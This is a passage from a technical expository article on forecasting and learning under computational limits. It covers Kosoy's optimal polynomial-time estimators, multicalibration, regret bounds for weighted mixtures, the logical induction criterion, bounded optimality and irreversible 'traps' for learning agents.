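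The proof also shows only that the chosen program's expected error exceeds the best available error by at most about 2/√l, plus some smaller terms. For l = 20, 2/√l is about 0.45, so the bound is useless, because always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 0.25. To bring 2/√l down to 0.01, l would have to be 40,000, and T would have more than 12,000 digits.

Drawing more samples would help. With l⁴ = 160,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the error of an average) implies that, with 95% probability, the measured errors of all 2.1 million programs are within 0.008 of their true values. The chosen program's error would then be within 0.016 of the lowest. This would take about 3 × 10¹¹ runs, and the search would still cover only programs of at most 20 bits. It includes programs of 100 characters, or 800 bits, only when T has 241 digits.

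Kosoy relates the method to Leonid Levin's universal search, which also tries all programs, and to the basic statistical learning principle of choosing the hypothesis with the smallest error on the data. Like the logical induction algorithm, the method shows that something with the right properties exists but is no guide to building it.

### Problems with no optimal estimator

Some problems have no optimal estimator unless the estimator receives advice. Suppose that all questions of size k have the same answer, which is "yes" if the kth program on some standard list halts and "no" if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The estimate 1/2, which is optimal for hard-core bits, is not optimal here, because an estimator that always outputs 1 is exactly right at infinitely many sizes and beats 1/2 by 0.25 at each of them.

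Kosoy's general argument compares an optimal estimator that has no advice with a rival that gets one bit of advice for each size. The bit can be the correct answer, so this rival makes no errors. If the bit is fixed at either value, the rival is an ordinary program without advice, and the optimal estimator's error exceeds that program's error by at most a vanishing amount. The sum of these two amounts bounds the excess error however the bit changes from size to size, so the estimator's own error must vanish. Rounding its estimates would then decide, for all but finitely many programs, whether they halt, which is impossible.

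This doesn't contradict the existence theorems, because advice of logarithmic length can hold the bit, and no efficient sampler can supply the answers. With the permissive error class, a similar argument shows that some computable problems have no optimal estimator without advice. It applies when every question of a given size has the same answer, the questions are easy to sample, and no randomised algorithm can find the answers in quasi-polynomial time.

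Reductions extend these results to other problems. Suppose a problem has no optimal estimator and can be translated into a second problem in a way that is reversible in the weak sense described earlier. Then the second problem has no estimator that satisfies the orthogonality condition.

Reductions also show that an optimal estimator for one problem can provide optimal estimators for a whole class. Kosoy considers problems in NP (those whose "yes" answers are easy to check) with questions that an efficient program can generate. Each question in a universal problem for this class has four parts: a random program for checking proofs, a time limit, a random program for generating questions, and a question that the second program has generated. If a problem has a 100-bit checker and a 100-bit generator, the probability that the two random programs begin with them is 2⁻²⁰⁰. This probability does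 not shrink as questions get longer, so an optimal estimator for the universal problem provides one for that problem, although the permitted error may be 2²⁰⁰ times as large.

The universal problem has an optimal estimator that uses logarithmic advice. Kosoy thinks it unlikely to have one that uses no advice, because such an estimator would give quasi-polynomial algorithms for all problems in NP that have only one instance of each size. As of the 2019 revision, it was still open whether constant-length advice is enough.

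### Correcting an estimate one test at a time

There is a much cheaper method for anyone who is content to satisfy the orthogonality condition for a fixed, limited collection of tests. Start with the constant estimate P = 1/2. Look for a test S in the collection, with values between −1 and 1, whose correlation with the errors,

c = E[(P − f) × S],

is larger than some tolerance in absolute value. If there is one, replace P by P − cS and look again. If there is none, stop.

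Each correction reduces the average squared error by at least c², by the same algebra that linked optimality to orthogonality. For yes-or-no questions, the error starts at 0.25 and can't fall below zero. With a tolerance of c = 0.05, each correction removes at least 0.0025, so at most 100 corrections are possible. This limit doesn't depend on the number of tests or on how hard f is to compute.

In the earlier example of numbers near 7614829 not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, suppose the tests are "always 1", "7 divides the number", "11 divides the number" and "13 divides the number". About 24% of these numbers are prime, so "always 1" has a correlation of 0.26 with the errors of the constant estimate 1/2. Correcting for it changes the estimate to 24% and reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.181. The procedure then stops. The estimate is still wrong for multiples of 7, but the correlation of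 its errors with the test for 7, calculated earlier as 0.034, is below the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 would catch this error but raise the limit on the number of corrections to 2,500.

Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a general theorem of this kind in 2009, the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) explains that, by this lemma, every function, however hard to compute, is indistinguishable from a low-complexity function described by a number of parameters that depends only on the tolerance. According to *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), the lemma unified several results that had seemed unrelated, including Russell Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma, which concerns where the difficulty of a function is concentrated, and a result about approximating large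 graphs.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness arrived at similar conditions in 2018. Each of their tests indicates whether a person belongs to a certain group. An estimator is multiaccurate if its errors have almost no correlation with any of the tests. Such an estimator can still be badly wrong within a group. If the estimate is 90% for half of a group and 10% for the other half, and the true rate is 50% in both halves, the errors cancel. Multicalibration, a stronger condition, excludes this by requiring the estimates to be calibrated within each group.

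In 2021, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues placed both conditions in a hierarchy called outcome indistinguishability, which uses tests to distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn according to the estimates. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) describes multiaccuracy and multicalibration as lower levels of this hierarchy, where tests have less access to the predictor than at higher levels. Kosoy's tests take both the question and the estimate as input, so they would detect that estimates of 90% are too high. The orthogonality condition is therefore closer to multicalibration, but it uses all efficient algorithms instead of a list of groups.

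Much recent work is about how many examples these conditions require. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration with an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ examples when the number of groups can grow as a power of 1/ε, while ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is a million examples instead of 10,000. If the number of groups is fixed, multicalibration also takes about 1/ε² examples.

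Calibrated multiaccuracy is a less demanding compromise, which requires calibration over the whole population but not within each group. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* uses it in place of multicalibration in one proof, and *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* reports that it is enough for several results that had previously required multicalibration. The same paper finds that letting the predictor randomise can reduce the number of examples needed for calibrated multiaccuracy, but not for multicalibration.

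This method cannot meet Kosoy's full standard. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026), which extends the method to questions with several possible answers, builds a predictor that has to run the tests it uses, so it is somewhat more complex than they are, though not much. If each test takes n² steps, an estimator with 100 corrections takes about 100n² steps, and a test with n³ steps might still predict its errors. No single polynomial time limit covers all polynomial-time tests. The tolerance also cannot be negligible, because for a tolerance of 2⁻ᵏ, the limit on the number of corrections is 4ᵏ/4.

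### When nobody can find the test

The bound of 100 corrections doesn't include the computation needed to find each test. With a list of a thousand tests, one can try each on a sample of questions with known answers. But if the collection contains every test that runs in n² steps, trying them all is infeasible, and finding a good one becomes a learning problem.

Cryptography shows that this problem can be intractable even if a perfect test exists. One can build a pseudorandom function from a one-way function. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish it from a random function. Suppose f is a pseudorandom function with values 0 and 1. The test 2f − 1 has a correlation of −1/2 with the errors of the constant estimate 1/2, the strongest possible correlation with those errors. Anyone with the key can run this test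 efficiently.

But no efficient learner can use examples to find it or any other test with a noticeable correlation. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the standard reason. If a learner could predict the pseudorandom function f even slightly better than chance, checking its predictions on new inputs would distinguish f from a random function, whose values on new inputs can't be predicted better than chance.

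Kosoy's search avoids this difficulty by excluding the rival that has the key. For f to be secure, the key's length must grow faster than logarithmically with the size of the question, so the key does not fit into advice of logarithmic length. A key with a fixed length of 128 bits would fit, and the search would eventually find it, but only after trying more than 2¹²⁸ programs.

### Learning without one-way functions

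If there are no one-way functions, these obstacles disappear. In 1990, Impagliazzo and Levin described a general prediction method for this case, called universal extrapolation. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines it as generating, given only the output of a program that uses random bits, random bits that could have led to that output, with nearly the right probabilities. This is possible for all efficient programs exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

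Universal extrapolation would remove the uncertainty from every problem that has a sampler of the kind Kosoy requires. Given a question, one could generate random choices that lead the sampler to that question, run the sampler with them, and record its answer. For yes-or-no samples, the average of 10,000 such answers would typically be within half a percentage point of the right answer. Estimates for hard-core bits would be close to 0 or 1. For problems with such samplers, lasting uncertainty of this kind therefore depends on the existence of one-way functions.

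*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) shows what else would be learnable in Pessiland, Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which some problems in NP are hard on average but there are no one-way functions. Computer users there would face hard problems without having secure cryptography, and nobody has proved that our world isn't Pessiland.

One of their theorems is about agnostic learning, in which a learner uses labeled examples to find a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best rule in some class. In Pessiland, a learner can do this efficiently on average even if the class contains every function, computable or not, as long as an efficient process generates the examples. If that process depends on s secret bits, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to s/ε², and this is optimal up to a constant factor. For s = 100 and ε =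 0.1, the number is 10,000 times the constant of proportionality. Kosoy's search is meant to provide a similar guarantee, but it would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ programs to guarantee including one that contains 100 secret bits.

Hirahara and Nanashima also show that several learning tasks are possible or impossible together. One of them, which looks much easier than the others, is to predict functions with small circuits slightly better than chance, on random inputs, when the learner may ask for the value of the function at any input it likes. If efficient learners can do this on average, there are no one-way functions, and efficient agnostic learning follows. Finding even a weakly correlated test is therefore hard in general exactly when one-way functions exist. (The precise statement also rules out functions that are hard to invert only at infinitely many sizes.)

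The learners are fast only on typical data. Their running time grows exponentially with the data's computational depth, which is large if a random program is much less likely to print the data within the time limit than with unlimited time. Efficient processes almost never produce very deep data.

Later work weakens or changes the assumption. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a time-bounded version counts only programs that finish quickly. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proved that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when the time-bounded version is mildly hard to compute on average. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows that if there are no one-way functions, any efficient way of compressing data from some source can be turned into a program that predicts the next bit about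 equally well. For a given source, it is enough that one particular function is easy to invert.

Under an assumption about time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) constructs an efficient predictor for all sequences that efficient randomised programs generate. This predictor is a counterpart to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method, which learns to predict any computable sequence but is uncomputable. The revised version of the paper also contains an efficient predictor that performs as well as any other efficient predictor. Kosoy has the same aim, but for separate questions rather than sequences.

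## How do the two standards compare with regret bounds?

The simplest proof of a regret bound also uses a market, and that market shows how the three kinds of guarantee are related.

### A weighted mixture of predictors

Suppose several predictors each give a probability of rain for the next day. A learner can combine the predictors by treating their prior weights as starting capital totaling $1. Each day, the learner's forecast p is the average of the predictors' probabilities, weighted by their current capital. The learner then multiplies the capital of predictor i, which gave probability pᵢ, by pᵢ/p if it rains and by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p) if it stays dry.

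For example, two predictors start with 50 cents each and give rain probabilities of 80% and 40%, so the learner says 60%. If it rains, the first predictor has 67 cents and the second has 33. If both repeat their forecasts the next day, the learner says 67%. The total always stays at $1 because p is the weighted average of the pᵢ.

The natural penalty here is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% always costs ln 2, or 0.69, while 90% costs 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. Let L be the learner's total log loss after some number of rounds, and Lᵢ that of predictor i. Multiplying all the factors together shows that a predictor with prior weight wᵢ now has a capital of

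wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ).

No predictor can have more than the total of $1, so

L − Lᵢ ≤ ln(1/wᵢ).

This holds after every round, for every predictor and every sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary chooses them. It is a standard theorem in learning theory. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves it for a market whose participants bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth (the Kelly criterion). The paper shows that the market price is then the wealth-weighted average of the participants' beliefs, and that wealth moves between them exactly as Bayes' rule would move probability.

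When the predictors are efficient programs, the mixture can give a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. (These weights add up to at most 1 if no program's text is the beginning of another's.) Its total excess loss over a 200-bit program is then at most ln(2²⁰⁰), or about 139 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Over a million rounds, that is at most about 0.00014 nats a round. A learner that predicts 50% for events that happen 60% of the time has an average excess loss of about 0.02 nats a round over one that predicts 60%. If a 200-bit program predicts 60%, the mixture can make this mistake for at most about 6,900 rounds, apart from chance variation.

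But the mixture is hard to compute because it has to run every program it includes, and there are about 10⁶⁰ strings of 200 bits. Even a much smaller mixture is slower than any of its members.

The constant is even smaller for squared error. *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, 2010) gives a bound of ½ ln(1/w), using a slightly different rule for combining the forecasts. For a 200-bit program, the learner's total squared error is then at most about 69 above the program's. For the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty, the same method only keeps the learner's loss below a multiple greater than 1 of the competitor's loss, plus a constant.

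### Tests as traders

The orthogonality condition also has a simple reading in terms of bets. Suppose that an estimator posts P(x) as the price of a share that pays f(x), and a trader buys S(x) shares, where a negative number means selling. The trader gains S(x) × (f(x) − P(x)). Its average gain over random questions is

E[S × (f − P)],

which is exactly the quantity that has to be close to zero. The condition therefore says that no efficient trader who holds at most one share per question makes a noticeable profit on average. It also excludes noticeable losses, since a trader who reliably loses could place the opposite orders.

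In the licence plate example, the test for multiples of 7 becomes a trader that sells one share at 24 cents whenever 7 divides the number, and never has to pay out. Its average profit equals the correlation of 0.034, which is 3.4 cents per question, or $34 on a thousand questions. If a trader's average profit per question is negligible, its total profit from repeating the bet on polynomially many questions is also negligible.

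Unlike the traders in the logical induction criterion, these traders may run the estimator's program to find the price before they place an order, because the estimator is efficient, and they may switch abruptly from buying to selling. Such traders could exploit a logical inductor, because some sentences, like χ, are about its own prices. This problem does not arise in estimation, because Kosoy fixes the function f before asking for an estimator, so the right answers cannot change in response to the estimates.

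A trader betting against an estimator may lose on many questions as long as it gains on average, whereas a trader that exploits a market must keep its losses bounded.

### From capped winnings to regret

Against a forecaster built like the logical induction algorithm, a trader that has prior weight w and is never down more than $1 can win at most 4/w dollars, or about $4.2 million if w is 2⁻²⁰. How much this cap restricts the forecaster depends on how the trader bets.

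Suppose that the price of an event is 50 cents every round, although it happens 60% of the time. A trader that buys one share a round gains 10 cents on average, so it needs about 42 million rounds to win $4.2 million. Another trader starts with $1 and always bets a fifth of its capital, as the Kelly criterion recommends here. Its capital grows by 20% when the event happens and shrinks by 20% when it doesn't. The logarithm of its capital therefore grows on average by

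0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

a round, and it reaches $4.2 million after about 760 rounds. A forecaster subject to the cap cannot keep the price at 50 cents for much longer than that.

Both figures apply only when each answer arrives before the next bet, and they don't account for temporary losses. The one-share trader has about a 30% chance of being more than $1 down at some point, and if that happens, only a higher cap applies to it. The reinvesting trader can never lose more than its first dollar, but luck can easily shorten or lengthen its time by a few hundred rounds.

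The general step works for any predictor. If a trader starts with $1 and always bets according to predictor i's probabilities, its capital follows the same rule as in the mixture, and after some number of rounds it has e^(L − Lᵢ) dollars. Its winnings cannot exceed 4/w, so

L − Lᵢ ≤ ln(1 + 4/w).

For w = 2⁻²⁰, this is 15.2 nats, compared with 13.9 for the plain mixture. The difference of about 1.4 nats is the price of the budget system in the algorithm. (The trader's order involves division by the price and by $1 minus the price. The rules for orders don't allow this when either is close to zero, so the trader has to limit its bets there.)

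Researchers had already made this connection in work on defensive forecasting, the older method of choosing forecasts at which a continuous opponent cannot gain. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) derives its regret bound from the experts' average capital, which starts at 1 and never increases, so none of the N experts can have more than N. Chernov and colleagues prove that defensive forecasting and the weighted mixture have the same loss bound whenever both apply.

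Reinvestment makes the cap much more useful than it first appeared, because the time a trader takes to reach the cap then depends on the cap's logarithm. For a trader with a 100-character program, the cap has 242 digits, but if the trader reinvests, the price in the example can stay at 50 cents for only about 28,000 rounds. Similarly, the trader that needed 230,000 years to reach its cap by gaining 5 cents a day needs about 300 days if it buys true claims at 95 cents and puts all its capital into each purchase. This works only if the claims are certain to be true and somebody settles each one the same day.

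The logical induction criterion alone implies something weaker. If an efficient predictor's advantage L − Lᵢ grew without limit, a trader that reinvested according to the predictor's probabilities would turn $1 into any amount and so exploit the market. A logical inductor's regret against each efficient predictor is therefore bounded by some constant when answers arrive immediately and prices stay away from $0 and $1. The criterion puts no limit on the size of this constant, since changing the prices on finitely many days can make it arbitrarily large.

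### When answers arrive late

All these calculations assume prompt answers, and with long delays even the best possible forecaster can have a large regret. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows this with a series of fair coins. A forecaster predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, as in the earlier list about digits of π, and learns how each coin landed only after making all the predictions about it.

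The best forecast is 50% every time, with a squared error of 0.25 a round. A gambler who always says "heads" with certainty has an error of 0 or 1. Whenever a coin lands heads, the predictions about that coin make up at least 90% of all predictions so far, and the gambler has been right on all of them. The gambler's average error is then at most 0.1, so a forecaster who always says 50% is behind by at least 0.15 a round. After the next coin that lands tails, the gambler is far behind again.

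No other forecaster can do better against both this gambler and one who always says "tails". To avoid a large regret, it would have to favor the correct outcome for every coin, and since the coins are fair, it will fail infinitely often. The average regret therefore does not converge to zero. Giving later predictions less weight would help with this series, but the same problem returns if the groups grow much faster.

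The solution is to compare two forecasters only on selected predictions, each made after the answer to the previous selected one has arrived. Every coin then counts at most once, and the gamblers lose their advantage. The resulting algorithm eventually matches any forecaster in its pool that gives the true probabilities on some part of the sequence. But it has no guarantee where the best available forecaster is good but not exactly right, and the bounds on how long it takes are very weak.

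Under the logical induction criterion, a gambler whose possible losses have no bound does not exploit the market, however much it wins when it is lucky. Suppose a gambler buys one share of "heads" at 50 cents for each prediction. Before the hundred predictions about the third coin are settled, it could lose $50 on them, and for the next coin it could lose $500. Its possible losses grow without bound, so a price of 50 cents satisfies the criterion even though the regret of that forecast keeps returning to a high level. When answers arrive promptly, the criterion implies a regret bound, but when delays grow, forecasts can satisfy the criterion without satisfying a regret bound.

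### What each standard covers

| | Regret bound for a mixture | Logical induction criterion | Optimal polynomial-time estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the questions come from | Any sequence, even from an adversary, with an answer after each round | All sentences of a formal language, some of which never get an answer | Random draws from a fixed distribution for each size |
| Finite or asymptotic | Finite: the bound holds after every round | Asymptotic, although the usual construction also has a finite cap on winnings | Asymptotic in the size of the question |
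| May the reasoner be slower than its competitors? | Yes, and a mixture is, because it runs them all | Yes, and for arithmetic it has to be | No, both must run in polynomial time, but a rival may use a higher power |
| When a reasoner can meet it | Always, for a countable class with prior weights and a suitable penalty such as log loss | Always, by a computable but extremely slow algorithm | For every problem with logarithmic advice, or without advice if a sampler supplies questions and answers (both with a permissive error class) |

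The third row matters because any standard of this kind has to restrict the competitors. No computable forecaster can be safe from every computable opponent, as the example of the trader that ran the reasoner's own program shows. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) makes the same point about asset prices that a program generates, and adds a converse: for every trading program, there is a computable sequence of prices on which all its active positions lose.

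Svozil also points out that a trader can do well against a benchmark without making a profit. Similarly, low regret does not mean good forecasts. If every predictor in the class gives 50% for a digit that is easy to compute, a mixture that also gives 50% has no regret. An optimal estimator would have to compute the digit, because it is compared with every efficient algorithm. A mixture can also include every efficient predictor, but then the mixture is not efficient.

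The logical induction criterion is the only one of the three that applies to undecided sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. Log loss and squared error both require a correct answer, and an estimation problem includes a function that supplies one. A market doesn't require one because traders can profit from the relations between sentences.

Undecided sentences can also serve as assumptions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that dividing a logical inductor's price for "φ and ψ" by its price for ψ, for every sentence φ, gives a logical inductor for the same axioms with ψ added. Someone unsure whether to accept a new axiom can therefore explore what follows from it without starting again. They also describe how to use this for ordinary forecasting, by letting undecided sentences stand for the bits of an observed sequence and conditioning on each bit as it arrives.

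A regret bound has the advantage when outcomes may depend on the learner's forecasts, because its proof makes no assumption about the outcomes. Chernov and colleagues also let the experts' advice depend on the learner's current forecast, as in "if you are going to say 60%, I say 70%". The bound still holds as long as this dependence is continuous. Logical induction places the same condition on traders for the same purpose.

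Optimal estimators can describe what an efficient reasoner can achieve without feedback. For example, 50% is an optimal estimate for a hard-core bit. A regret bound can at best guarantee that a learner does about as well as its competitors after seeing the answers to many earlier questions.

### Forecasting with incomplete models

Competitors in a mixture have to give a probability for everything the learner forecasts. But someone may know one regularity in a sequence and have no opinion about the rest. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of a sequence of bits, numbered from zero, in which each odd-numbered bit copies the bit before it. The even-numbered bits may come from a process too complicated to predict, but a good forecaster should still learn to give the copying a probability close to 1.

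There were two usual ways to set up such a problem. In the realizable setting, one of the learner's hypotheses is the true distribution of the whole sequence, and the forecasts converge to the right ones. This requires the world to be simpler than the forecaster, which Kosoy thinks is often unrealistic. In the unrealizable setting, the sequence can be anything and the learner only has to match its competitors. Bounds for this setting usually cover only short-term forecasts, because a learner that forecasts far ahead gets too little feedback.

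An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over sequences, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members. The model is correct if the true distribution is in the set. The model in the example contains every distribution in which odd bits copy even ones. An adversary may choose any of these distributions, and may even base the even bits on the forecasts.

Kosoy's main result is that, for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every correct model on the list. Several models can be correct at once, since a sequence may have more than one regularity. In the example, the forecaster learns that the next odd bit will copy its neighbour, and that the odd bit a hundred places later will copy its own. How far ahead the forecasts become reliable depends on how much weight one chooses beforehand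 to give the distant future.

The forecaster works like the logical induction algorithm, but each model has its own gamblers, who place only bets that are profitable on average if the model is correct. The gambler for the copying model bets that the next odd bit will match whenever the forecaster gives this a probability below, say, 95%. The theorem is asymptotic, but the earlier calculation also gives a finite bound here. If the gambler has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and reinvests everything, the forecaster assigns the next match a probability below 95% in at most about 300 rounds.

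A weighted mixture can also handle this example. Online learning has a version called sleeping experts, in which a predictor may make no forecast in some rounds. The learner can treat a missing forecast as equal to its own, so the predictor's capital doesn't change in that round. The regret against that predictor then includes only the rounds in which it made a forecast.

Even when an incomplete model doesn't give exact probabilities, it can restrict them. If the possible observations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a model may specify only that the next one is odd. If they are 0, 1 and 2, another model may specify only that each has a probability of at least 10%. As Kosoy notes, this second model fits any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. Neither model gives a probability for every observation, so neither could be an ordinary member of a mixture. The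 paper doesn't consider how much computation the forecaster needs.

### Learning under any efficient process

An efficient learner can also learn to answer its questions without predicting the process that produces them. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees a series of T items, guesses a yes-or-no label for each, and then learns the true label. The items may depend on one another in complicated ways, but the same rule determines every label. The learner's regret is its number of mistakes minus that of the best rule in some class.

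The difficulty of a class depends on its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number d of items that the rules in the class can label in all 2ᵈ possible ways. For example, threshold rules label every number from some cut-off upward "yes" and every smaller number "no". They can label a single number either way, but they can never label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no", so their VC dimension is 1.

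If the items are independent draws from one distribution, a learner can learn any class with finite VC dimension. But an adversary who chooses the items can make even thresholds impossible to learn by always presenting the number halfway between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" so far. Either answer is consistent with some threshold, so the learner can do no better than guess each time.

Voitovych and colleagues replace the adversary with a process that some unknown program can simulate within a known polynomial time limit. A single algorithm then works for all such processes. It has three steps:

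1. It builds a universal simulator, which roughly amounts to choosing a random program and running it within the time limit. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process, any series of items is at most about 2ᴷ × K² times less likely under the simulator than under the true process.
2. It draws many items from the simulator and lists all the ways in which rules in the class can label them. For thresholds, a thousand different numbers have only 1,001 possible labelings. In general, the number of labelings grows at most like the number of items to the power d.
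3. It turns each labeling into a predictor and runs a weighted mixture of these predictors on the real items.

Up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most

d log T + d × 2ᴷ × K².

The first term is roughly the regret for independent items. The second is the added regret from not knowing the process, and it doesn't grow with T, so the average regret per item goes to zero. For K = 20 and d = 1, the second term is about 420 million mistakes. A much slower algorithm, with a running time exponential in T, reduces it to d × K, which is 20. A similar gap separates the trader that buys one share a round from the trader that reinvests. If w is the weight of the true process in the simulator, the second term is about 1/w for the fast algorithm and about ln(1/w) for the slow one.

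This result has a finite bound, like a mixture, and relies on generated questions, like Kosoy's search for the best program. But the bound compares the learner only with the rules in one class, not with all efficient algorithms. The running time is polynomial in Tᵈ and in the time limit for the process, assuming a subroutine that finds a rule consistent with given labels. The class of all programs of up to 200 bits can have a VC dimension of about 200, and T²⁰⁰ steps is infeasible even for T = 10. Voitovych and colleagues also prove that some exponential dependence on d is unavoidable for learners that use the simulator in this way.

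The target must also be realizable, meaning that the rule behind the labels belongs to the class. The process itself can be as complicated as the time limit allows. Agnostic learning, where no rule in the class has to be perfect, is impossible in general. For any finite number of samples from the simulator, even an exact one, there are a process and a labeling rule for which the regret against thresholds grows in proportion to T. This is surprising because, when items are independent, any class that can be learned in the realizable case can also be learned agnostically, though more slowly.

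A stronger simulator removes the obstacle. If the learner can give it the items seen so far and ask for a random continuation, agnostic learning becomes possible with a regret of about

√(d × T × (1 + D)),

where D measures how far the simulator's distribution is from the true one. With d = 1, D = 29 and a million items, this is about 5,500 extra mistakes, ignoring constants, or roughly half a percent. The subroutine now has to find the rule that fits imperfect labels best.

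For the universal simulator, D is never much more than K, so such continuations would allow agnostic learning under every efficient process. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can generate them. If one-way functions don't exist, universal extrapolation would make generating them possible for typical data. Continuations are easy to generate for some narrower families, such as linear dynamical systems, in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state plus random noise. Voitovych and colleagues obtain an efficient agnostic learner for these systems even when the matrix is unknown and the influence of early states never fades.

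## Do the standards carry over from forecasting to acting?

An agent's actions can change which choices it has later, whereas forecasting the digits of π does not change the digits. Deciding what to do also takes time, during which opportunities pass. Two decades before the 2016 proposals, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defined a standard for agents with limited computing power that accounts for the time they spend thinking.

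### The best program for a machine

The standard, bounded optimality, ranks whole programs instead of single actions. The definition assumes a fixed machine, a set of environments with probabilities, and a utility for every possible course of events. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine has a higher expected utility. Slow computation automatically lowers a program's expected utility, because events continue while the program runs.

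Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it would lose on time. Eight megabytes are 2²⁶ bits, so the memory can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) different programs. At least one of them has the highest expected score against a given population of grandmasters, which makes it bounded-optimal. The machine can run that program, but nobody knows which one it is.

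The best program is easy to find in much smaller problems. Suppose an agent has three rules for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the deadline is known to be 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second rule. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, an optimal program runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule. It has a decision worth 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and one worth 0.5 if it falls later, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

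Exact optimality is too hard to achieve in most cases, so they also define an asymptotic version. A program meets it if, for some constant k, the program on a machine k times as fast does at least as well as any other program on the original machine, in the worst environment of each sufficiently high complexity. This lets a designer ignore some details, such as when a deadline is likely to fall. In their example, one program prepares in turn for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. It runs nothing for the first, the 2-second rule for the second and again for the third, and the 7-second rule for the last. On a machine four times as fast, it has the 0.2 decision after half a second and the 0.7 decision after 2.75 seconds. It is never behind the optimal program on the slower machine, and its expected value is about 0.55.

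### Low regret as a substitute

Someone who can't find the best program might hope to build a learner that gradually comes to perform about as well. Such a learner would have low regret against every polynomial-time policy, where a policy is a rule that picks each action based on what has happened so far. This standard would extend the guarantee for weighted mixtures of forecasters to agents, but it differs from bounded optimality in several ways.

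The learner may be slower than its competitors because a mixture runs every policy it includes. A chess program that takes a hundred times as long as the best program to find the same moves will lose on time. Asymptotic bounded optimality lets a program run on a machine that is faster by a constant factor, but a learner that keeps adding policies needs a factor that grows without limit.

Requiring the learner itself to run in polynomial time is a weak constraint if its average regret only has to vanish eventually. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe an old trick for getting around it. A learner that needs an exponentially long computation can act arbitrarily until it has collected so much data that the computation is polynomial in the amount of data, and its average regret still goes to zero. For example, if the computation takes 2⁴⁰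 steps and the learner may use T² steps by round T, it only has to wait until round 2²⁰, or about one million. To exclude the trick, they require the total regret to stay below T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α above zero.

Low regret is also a property of long-run averages. A chess program could lose its first million games and still have average regret that tends to zero, whereas bounded optimality counts every game in the expected utility.

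Russell and Subramanian proved that an agent can learn a nearly bounded-optimal program in a simple setting. The agent learns one rule for each running time from examples, estimates how good each rule is, and arranges the rules in the best order. If each rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the optimum. The proof assumes that the environment resets after every decision, so it doesn't cover settings where an early action can determine everything that follows. The assumption is reasonable for their main application, a mail sorter, because the next letter is the same whatever the machine did with the last one.

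### Traps

Kosoy gives a minimal example of an irreversible choice in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview of a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents. In one environment, action A puts the agent permanently in a state with a reward of −1 per round, and action B puts it permanently in a state with a reward of +1 per round. In a second environment, the effects of A and B are swapped. Such an irreversible step is called a trap.

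Suppose a learner takes A first with probability q. Its expected regret after T rounds is 2qT in the first environment and 2(1 − q)T in the second. These add up to 2T, so in at least one environment the regret averages at least 1 per round, however large T is. More computing power would not help, because the learner must choose before it has seen anything that distinguishes the two environments. By contrast, a forecaster that starts with equal weights on two predictors never falls more than 0.69 nats behind the better one, because it can move its weight to that predictor after a mistake.

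The example needs only two competing policies, "always A" and "always B", and both take almost no computation. Low regret against all polynomial-time policies is therefore impossible without restricting the environments.

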